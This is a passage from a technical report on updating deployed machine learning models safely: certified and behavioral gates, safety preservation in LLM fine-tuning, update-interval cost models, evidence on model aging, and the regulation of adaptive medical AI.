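In the experiments, all the guarantees survived the update. The networks had between 139 and about 4,600 neurons. The table shows results for image classifiers that were trained on five classes and then learned five more. Each classifier had 25 certificates proving that small changes to particular images would not change their classification.

| Retraining method | Digits: certificates kept | Digits: accuracy | Objects: certificates kept | Objects: accuracy |
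|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 46.9% | 0 | 37.0% |
| Guided by certificates | 25 | 74.7% | 25 | 33.0% |
| With 20% of the old data | 23 | 93.0% | 4 | 46.8% |
| With certificates and old data | 25 | 93.2% | 25 | 39.8% |

The extra examples were mainly responsible for preserving the properties. Adding them without the other steps also preserved all 25 in both classifiers. Only one of the 42 collision-avoidance networks needed its biases adjusted, which lowered its accuracy from 86.2% to 85.2%. On the object images, however, preserving the certificates lowered accuracy by seven points when old data were available.

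Certificates can remain valid after an update even when the network fails on inputs they don't cover. Pham and Sun taught a network the digits 0 and 1, then retrained it four times, adding two digits each time. All 25 original certificates, which covered only images of 0 and 1, were still valid at the end, but accuracy on the digits 2 to 7 was zero. Keeping 20% of the old data raised overall accuracy from 34.2% to 89.5%.

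### Limiting changes in behavior

A gate can also limit how much a model's outputs change, however much its weights change. *Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors* (Ariq and Shahid, 2026) compares the old and candidate models on anchors, which are earlier cases kept out of the candidate's training. The comparison does not require correct answers for the anchors.

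The gate tests mixtures of the two models, with weights

$$\theta(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{old}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{new}}.$$

It tries values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and selects the largest one for which

$$\max_{z\in A}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid z)\,\Vert\,\pi_\alpha(\cdot\mid z)\big)\le\epsilon.$$

Here $A$ is the set of anchors and $\pi(\cdot\mid z)$ is a model's probability for each answer to case $z$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. Using the maximum prevents small changes on most anchors from hiding a large change on one.

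Suppose a linear classifier with two possible answers gives "walking" a probability of 90% on the most affected anchor, and the candidate gives it 60%. The full update has a divergence of 0.226, which exceeds the budget of 0.05. A half step gives 79% and a divergence of 0.046, which is within the budget. The next step, $\alpha=0.55$, exceeds it at 0.057, so the gate releases the half step.

Ariq and Shahid tested the gate on smartphone sensor data from people doing six activities. The classifier learned from five groups of people in turn. Forgetting is the average drop from a group's best accuracy to its final accuracy.

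| Method | Final average accuracy | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without a gate | 93.04% | 1.01 |
| Replay | 93.17% | 0.85 |
| Gate with a budget of 0.05 | 88.48% | 0.00 |
| Frozen after the first group | 84.42% | 0.00 |

The gate prevented about one point of forgetting, but final accuracy was 4.56 points lower than with ungated fine-tuning. A stricter budget of 0.02 lowered accuracy further, to 86.17%. The gate seems a poor choice if the aim is to classify activities accurately, but it could make sense if changing the answer to an anchor would be much more harmful than learning slowly.

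The measurements establish only that the released models stayed within the budget on the anchors, of which there were at most 1,280. A wider guarantee needs two assumptions. Every protected case must lie within a distance $\rho$ of some anchor, and the divergence must change by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The divergence is then at most

$$\epsilon+L\rho$$

on all protected cases. If $L$ were 0.5 and $\rho$ were 0.2, the limit would be 0.15, three times the budget that the gate checked. Ariq and Shahid estimated neither quantity, so their experiment does not establish the wider guarantee. Random anchors may also miss rare situations. The study is a small preprint, with one linear classifier and three random seeds.

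As with bio-creep, small changes can add up even if each update stays within a valid limit. With two possible answers, three updates that each stay within a budget of 0.05 could lower one answer's probability from 90% to 78%, then 64%, then 49%, reversing the answer. Ariq and Shahid therefore recommend also comparing new versions with a stable reference version.

### The 2023 assurance architecture

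All these guarantees compare models on a fixed task, but a model can also fail because its environment changes. Goodman and colleagues proposed an architecture for the US Navy to track activity on the decks of aircraft carriers and assault ships. It includes components intended to anticipate this kind of failure.

A world model trained on the initial data generates images like those the system may encounter. A predictor uses these images to simulate how the whole system will perform. A certifier then checks whether the predicted behavior meets the specification for a certain period, and estimates when the system might fail and how likely failure is. In principle, this could support a certificate with an expiration date.

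The experiments covered monitoring and retraining. Autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct images, made larger errors on digits rotated further from those in their training data, so these errors could reveal unfamiliar inputs without correct labels. The classifiers' confidence scores also correlated with their accuracy, which is useful because accuracy cannot be measured directly during operation. Goodman and colleagues left experiments on prediction and certification to future work, so they have not shown that the certifier can forecast a failure. A run-time monitor can detect some problems as they arise, but it does not certify future behavior.

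### What exists for large language models

Certified regions have been applied to language models only in a limited form. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained one linear layer to detect hate speech from text embeddings produced by several language models, certified a box for that layer, and then updated it on five other data sets. The box guaranteed a useful minimum accuracy on the original data, though the restriction sometimes slightly lowered accuracy on the new data. Tests on sentiment in several languages also gave useful guarantees. But the language models stayed frozen, so the guarantees cover updates to a small text classifier, not to a model that writes answers.

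Range calculations become less precise as networks get deeper and wider. Suppose two neurons always have the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The difference is always 0, but the calculation tracks each neuron separately and gives a range from −1 to 1. Such errors build up across layers. To keep the final range narrow enough, the method may have to allow almost no change in the early layers.

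Developers have reason to want guarantees for whole language models. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safeguards. It also describes SafeLoRA, which projects some updates onto a subspace calculated from the difference between a model's aligned and unaligned versions. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another projection, meant to keep layer outputs unchanged on harmful prompts. Both methods resemble projection onto a certified box, but neither comes with a proof that every model in the permitted subspace will refuse a new harmful request.

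Keeping the weights close to their old values does not by itself guarantee that a model stays safe. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) derives a limit on how much a model's rate of unsafe answers can change when its weight changes are limited. The result depends on how sharply that rate can respond to the weights, which the paper does not estimate. The limit restricts improvements in safety as well as losses.

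*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu et al., 2026) confines updates to boxes in language models with up to 27 billion weights. The boxes come from the rounding that developers use to store models compactly. An update may move each weight only within the interval that rounds to its original stored value, so an operator can remove the update and recover the released model exactly. The researchers do not claim that the original safety tests apply to the updated model. In one failed run, every weight was inside its interval, but the model's perplexity was 2.1 million, which made it useless at predicting text.

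In two runs, an eight-billion-weight model learned six sets of facts in turn, with rehearsal of old material and periodic re-rounding of its weights. Recall of every earlier set ended at 92.8% or more of its initial level in both runs. But in one run, learning became harder as updates accumulated, with recall of newly taught facts falling from 76% for the first set to 38% for the last.

Ariq and Shahid cite STABLE, a behavioral gate for language models that can shrink or reject a LoRA update if the model's answers change too much. They did not compare their own gate with STABLE or test theirs on a language model.

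### Choosing what to preserve

Like run-time assurance, a formal guarantee requires a property that software can check. For "do not flatter users", engineers could train a classifier to score flattery and certify that the score stays low, but the guarantee would be unreliable wherever the classifier scores flattery incorrectly.

Preserving old behavior can also preserve an old error, such as flagging the 28% ownership stake in Akhtyamov's credit example after the rule has changed. Suppose this case is an anchor that the old model flags with 95% probability and a corrected linear model would flag with 5% probability. The full correction has a divergence of 2.65, which is 53 times a budget of 0.05, so the gate would release only a fifth of the update. The model would still flag the case with 85% probability. A certified box would have the same problem if its specification required the old answer.

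Ariq and Shahid say that operators need explicit exceptions and human authorization for such corrections. Here, that would mean removing the outdated anchor. Removing an anchor changes what the gate guarantees, so the operator should record the removal as carefully as an update to the model.

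## The cost of delay against the cost of a bad update

Proofs, statistical tests and outside reviews make bad updates less likely, but they also keep an older model in service for longer. Whether the protection is worth the delay depends on how fast the old model gets worse and how much harm a bad update would do. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* credits Žliobaitė and colleagues with asking in 2015 when an update is worth making and framing the answer as a return on investment.

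### An illustrative model

The numbers in this model are invented. Suppose a hospital's software makes $d$ more errors a day for each day since its training data ended. The maker updates it every $T$ days, and each update spends $L$ days in review. A new version's training data is therefore $L$ days old when the version enters service and $L+T$ days old when the next one replaces it, so the data's average age in service is $L+T/2$.

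Let $K$ be the cost of an update, measured in errors. It combines the cost of the review with the expected harm from bad updates that get through. The total daily loss is

$$C(T)=d\left(L+\frac{T}{2}\right)+\frac{K}{T}.$$

A longer interval makes the software older on average but spreads $K$ over more days. The loss is lowest where its slope, $d/2-K/T^2$, is zero, which gives

$$T^*=\sqrt{\frac{2K}{d}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad C(T^*)=dL+\sqrt{2Kd}.$$

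With $d=0.1$ and $K=5$, the best interval is 10 days. At that interval, the total loss is 4.0 errors a day if review takes 30 days and about 1.0 if it takes five hours.

The best interval between updates does not depend on how long the review takes. With a 30-day review, the maker would have three candidates under review at once. If it could review only one at a time, it would have to update every 30 days, and the loss would rise to 4.7. Composer's five-hour cycle would be the best interval only if each update caused about 0.002 errors, although Cursor also needs quick releases to collect training data.

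The formula assumes that every update passes in full, but Ma and Wu's paired gate held back many good updates, and Ariq and Shahid's behavioral gate weakened them. If the hospital's gate passed a random 40% of updates, the average wait, not counting the review, would rise from 5 days to 20, adding 1.5 errors a day.

### Weak reviews, permanent harm and sudden change

A quick review may also miss more bad updates. Suppose either review costs the equivalent of 4 errors and a bad update causes 1,000.

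| Review time | Chance that an update is bad and passes | $K$ | Best interval | Daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.1% | 5 | 10 days | 4.0 |
| 5 hours | 0.1% | 5 | 10 days | 1.0 |
| 5 hours | 1% | 14 | 17 days | 1.7 |
| 5 hours | 10% | 104 | 46 days | 4.6 |

The quick review is the better choice until the chance reaches about 7.5%. A maker with a weak check should also update less often, even though the check would allow more frequent updates.

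The harm from a bad update depends partly on how long it stays in use. If it causes 50 errors a day, removing it after two days instead of 20 reduces the total from 1,000 to 100. But rollback cannot reverse a death or an unnecessary operation, so the risk of permanent harm justifies more checking beforehand. Suppose a longer review would halve the chance of a bad update getting through, from 1% to 0.5%. If a bad update did harm worth 100 errors, the longer review would be justified only if the delay caused harm worth less than 0.5 errors on average. If the harm were worth 10,000 errors, that limit would rise to 50.

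An average can be a poor guide when the harm is catastrophic. If a system is updated every 10 days and each update has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 31%. To keep the yearly chance below 1%, a regulator would need each update's chance to be below about 0.03%, whatever the consequences of delay.

Drift can also be sudden. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026), a paper on software that estimates measurements of semiconductor wafers from sensor data, describes gradual drift as equipment ages and abrupt shifts after maintenance or process adjustments.

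Suppose the hospital's software stays accurate until its patients change, which happens every 100 days on average. Each change adds 10 errors a day until a version trained on the new patients arrives. With scheduled updates, the average loss is the same as before, because the daily error count still rises by an average of $10/100=0.1$ per day, but most of the updates achieve nothing. If staff updated only after a change, and could detect it and collect enough data within two days, the daily loss would fall to 3.25 with the 30-day review and 0.27 with the five-hour one. With the longer review, there would still be about 300 extra errors after each change. The hospital could avoid some of them by withdrawing the software until the new version was ready.

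Collecting data to retrain a model may take longer than testing the new version. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) describes a digital twin, a computer model kept in step with a physical process, for additive manufacturing. After detecting drift, the software collects 300 data points to retrain the model and another 50 to compare the new version with the old one. Skipping the comparison would shorten the wait by only a seventh. After a switch to the new version, the drift detector needs 700 points to recalibrate, so a second change soon afterward could go undetected.

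### Evidence on aging

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) measured how models get worse with age. They combined four common types of model with 32 data sets on weather, hospital waits, flight delays and share prices. For each of the 128 combinations, they simulated thousands of deployments. In each simulation, they chose a random date, trained a model on data from the year before that date and tested it on data from some time later. They then divided the model's squared error on the later data by its squared error when it was new.

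Models got worse with age in 91% of the combinations, even though the researchers had excluded data with abrupt changes in the outcome. This is good evidence that aging is common, but it does not show how fast models age, because the paper sets no minimum increase in error that counts as degradation. Many of the combinations also use similar data, since 15 of the data sets come from airports and 11 from individual shares. Some of the aging in the share data may reflect rising prices. If a share's price doubles and the model's percentage error stays the same, its squared error quadruples.

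The results also cast doubt on whether $d$ is constant. Some models got worse gradually, while others failed abruptly after a long period of good performance. On one weather data set, a neural network was accurate for a year and then deteriorated, while a simpler linear model remained accurate. In other cases the typical error stayed low but the worst errors grew, which a monitor of average accuracy could miss.

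Later studies found aging in other fields. In *Dyport*, a benchmark for models that generate biomedical hypotheses, every model trained on data up to 2015 gradually got worse between 2016 and 2022. *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (2026) tracked a classifier that identifies internet-connected devices by their traffic. The classifier's performance declined over two years of weekly measurements, but it still worked well during a period when the traffic differed statistically from the training data.

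A model's aging may also slow over time. *Persistence and Change in National Production Networks* (2026) examined how quickly economic tables for 25 countries become outdated. The error grew roughly with the square root of age, reaching 9.2% after two years, 14.7% after five and 21.2% after ten. If a machine learning model aged the same way, it would lose accuracy fastest in its first few days. Cutting a new version's age from 30 days to 25 would gain only about a fifth as much as cutting it from five days to zero.

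### What updating gains

The gain from updating can be large after a major change. *Darpan* (2026) describes a digital twin that predicts how a computing system will perform. Its designers put extra load on the processors and the network without signalling the change to the prediction methods. Afterward, a model that was never updated had an average error of 79.1%. Adapting with a simple sliding window of data achieved most of the improvement, with an error of 23.9%, compared with 20.3% for Darpan's own method.

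More frequent updates may reduce error only slightly. In *ADORN* (2026), a study of models for mobile networks, error was 15% to 16% when models were retrained eight times per simulated episode, and 17% to 18% under a learned policy that retrained them only one to three times. Timing can matter as well as frequency. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) reports that a cautious learned policy did better than a fixed schedule that retrained at a matching rate.

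Evidence from factories supports regular updates. *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (2026) found that model quality quickly deteriorated without retraining in nearly all the scenarios it tested. Performance improved fairly steadily as retraining became more frequent, and the paper suggests retraining every five batches of material. At its Immenstadt site, Bosch uses a system that helps workers recognize faults in anti-lock brakes, and retrains it weekly. The company says this continuously improves the system's success rate, but gives no figures.

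The advantage of learning is less certain in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), which studies software that predicts when a robot is about to fail. A version that kept adjusting its final stage did better than a frozen one on four of five simulated test suites. But on the main suite, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement extended to zero, and no method was best on every suite.

### Retraining that does not help, or does harm

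*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a clear example of retraining that had little effect. Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers that should contain the correct one a chosen share of the time. The researchers retrained the models every quarter on the three tasks where the share of sets containing the correct answer had fallen severely. That share rose by 18.9 percentage points on one task and 15.5 on another, but neither gain was statistically significant after correction for testing several tasks. On the third task, it rose only from 0% to 2.2%.

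Standard drift detectors found changes in all eight tasks in that study, but the size of the detected change barely correlated with the loss of reliability. Some tasks needed no retraining. Vela and colleagues likewise conclude that data drift is not enough to decide when to retrain. An operator should therefore also measure the model's errors where correct answers are available.

Retraining can also have mixed effects even when a model clearly needs to change. *How to Train Your Filter* (2026) tested filters that use a model to guess whether an item belongs to a stored set. As the set changed, filters that were not retrained sometimes had about 1,000 times as many false positives as an alternative that adapts without retraining a model. Periodic retraining did not help consistently across data sets.

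Recent data can be misleading when failures take time to appear. If 5% of a factory's parts eventually fail but only 1% fail in the first month, a model trained only on parts made last month would learn a failure rate of 1%. Using older data would correct this but make the model slower to learn about new products.

Repeated retraining can make a model worse if its predictions influence the outcomes it learns from. Suppose a shop promotes products it expects to sell, so that sales equal 10 plus $b$ times the forecast. Each new forecast equals the latest sales. With $b=0.5$, the forecasts settle at 20. With $b=1.5$, they run 10, 25, 47.5 and keep growing, so more frequent retraining would speed up the growth. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) describes earlier proofs that retraining settles when the model's influence is small. It also proves that even a weak signal the model cannot influence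 can stabilize some strong feedback loops, if the training method uses suitable normalization or regularization.

### Whether a check is worth its cost

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* tested whether it helps to try out new model versions before full release. It scored policies on 13 data streams by counting correct predictions and subtracting penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks. When the penalty for retraining equaled that for one wrong prediction, removing the trial stage improved the score on 11 streams. On a stream with deliberately corrupted data, the full policy rolled back some bad models but still scored lower than policies that simply retrained. With higher retraining penalties, the full policy beat three simpler policies at once on four streams, but only within limited penalty ranges.

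The experiment supports fast updating where each mistake does little harm and the next version soon corrects it. It is not evidence about medicine or aviation, because its wrong predictions all counted equally and none did permanent harm.

A check was much more valuable in *Living Context Graphs* (2026), which describes software that answers questions about company databases. The software saves definitions and reporting conventions from earlier questions with verified answers. It answered 20 of 146 new questions correctly before learning, 29 after learning without an admission check on what it saved, and 53 with the check. The check made the store of saved entries only about 16% smaller, so a fairly small number of bad entries seems to have removed most of the benefit. One likely reason for the different result is that a retrained model replaces its predecessor, while a bad saved entry can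 affect answers until someone removes it.

Rare but severe failures can also make a check worthwhile. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (2026) measured how updating a language model on a passage affected its predictions of later text. The median harm stayed near zero, but the average grew as more severe cases appeared. All the worst results came from four of the 24 sources of text. A developer who tested a few typical updates could easily have missed the severe cases. Making every update smaller reduced the harm but did not reveal which passages were dangerous.

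### Locked and adaptive medical systems

In medicine, delayed updates and bad updates can both harm patients. Hatherley and Sparrow (2022), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, quote Babic and colleagues' question of whether a regulator should authorize only the version it has examined or an algorithm that can continue to learn. Locking the algorithm withholds improvements from patients, including those that would fit it to a person's changing body or a hospital's population. Letting it learn exposes patients to risks that did not exist when the regulator approved it.

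One possible compromise is for a regulator to permit learning but continuously monitor the system for errors and harm. Hatherley and Sparrow think changes over time would seem to require such monitoring, but they argue that differences between hospitals have been neglected. If each hospital's copy learns from its own patients, the copies will eventually be able to give different answers for the same patient data. Regulators would then have to monitor every copy. If each of 100 copies independently had a 1% chance of serious failure in a year, the chance of at least one failure would be 63%. Hatherley and Sparrow expect the cost of monitoring to discourage manufacturers, and warn that a catastrophic failure in one copy could undermine support for all the others.

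Monitoring would not solve every problem with adaptive medical systems. Doctors may be unable to learn a system's weaknesses before it changes again. A patient who returns to an adaptive surgical robot might face different risks from last time, and the manufacturer might be unable to describe them for the consent form. An attacker who feeds false data to a learning system can affect all its future decisions, whereas an attack on a locked system affects only individual outputs. Some copies of a system may also stop improving while others continue, leaving patients at certain hospitals with an effectively obsolete version.

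Hospitals can avoid differences between their models through federated learning, in which they train one shared model without pooling their patients' records. This requires compatible data and new computing equipment, which some hospitals cannot afford. A shared model may also work best for the largest group of patients and poorly for minorities. Hatherley and Sparrow therefore do not assume that identical software is fair. A local version might give a marginalized community better care than the shared one, even though it creates differences between hospitals.

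The delay model gives a rough idea of how large that benefit would need to be. Suppose $K=5$, with 4 for the review and 1 for the expected harm at each hospital. If 100 hospitals share a version and divide its review equally, $K$ falls to 1.04 for each hospital, and the best interval between updates falls from 10 days to 4.6. Excluding the loss caused by the review delay, each hospital's daily loss falls from 1.0 to 0.46. Local versions would have to prevent at least 0.54 errors a day at the average hospital to make up the difference. They might do so where patients differ greatly, but a small hospital might not have enough data to tell. An average also wouldn't show who benefits, so the decision should consider the groups that the shared model serves worst.

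### Which uses suit each approach

| Feature of the use | Favors fast automatic updating | Favors prior authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Aging | The model loses much of its value within days | The model stays accurate for months |
| Feedback | Correct answers arrive quickly and expose most faults | Answers arrive late or miss serious faults |
| Harm | Errors are minor and a rollback ends them | Errors can kill, injure or cause other permanent harm |
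| Persistence | Each version replaces the last | Bad changes remain and influence later ones |
| Users | People can ignore a poor answer | Experts must know how the current version behaves |

Advertising and video recommendation have most of the features in the middle column, at least when the concern is a poor recommendation rather than a lasting effect on users. A system that helps a pilot land has most of the features in the right-hand column.

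During an epidemic, a sepsis model may become outdated within days, but a bad replacement could kill patients. A regulator could approve in advance a narrow set of emergency changes and the tests they must pass. The hospital would also need a way to work without the model until a new version passed.

The choice of review also depends on who bears the harm. Suppose a company bears the full cost of aging, through lost customers, but only a tenth of the harm from bad updates. It can choose between the 30-day review and the five-hour review that lets through a bad update 10% of the time. Counting only its own losses, the quick review costs 1.7 a day and the slow one 3.9, so the company chooses the quick one and updates every 17 days. Counting everyone's losses, that choice costs 7.1 a day, compared with 4.0 for the slow review. An outside authority could require the slow review, or make the company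 pay for all the harm and let it choose.
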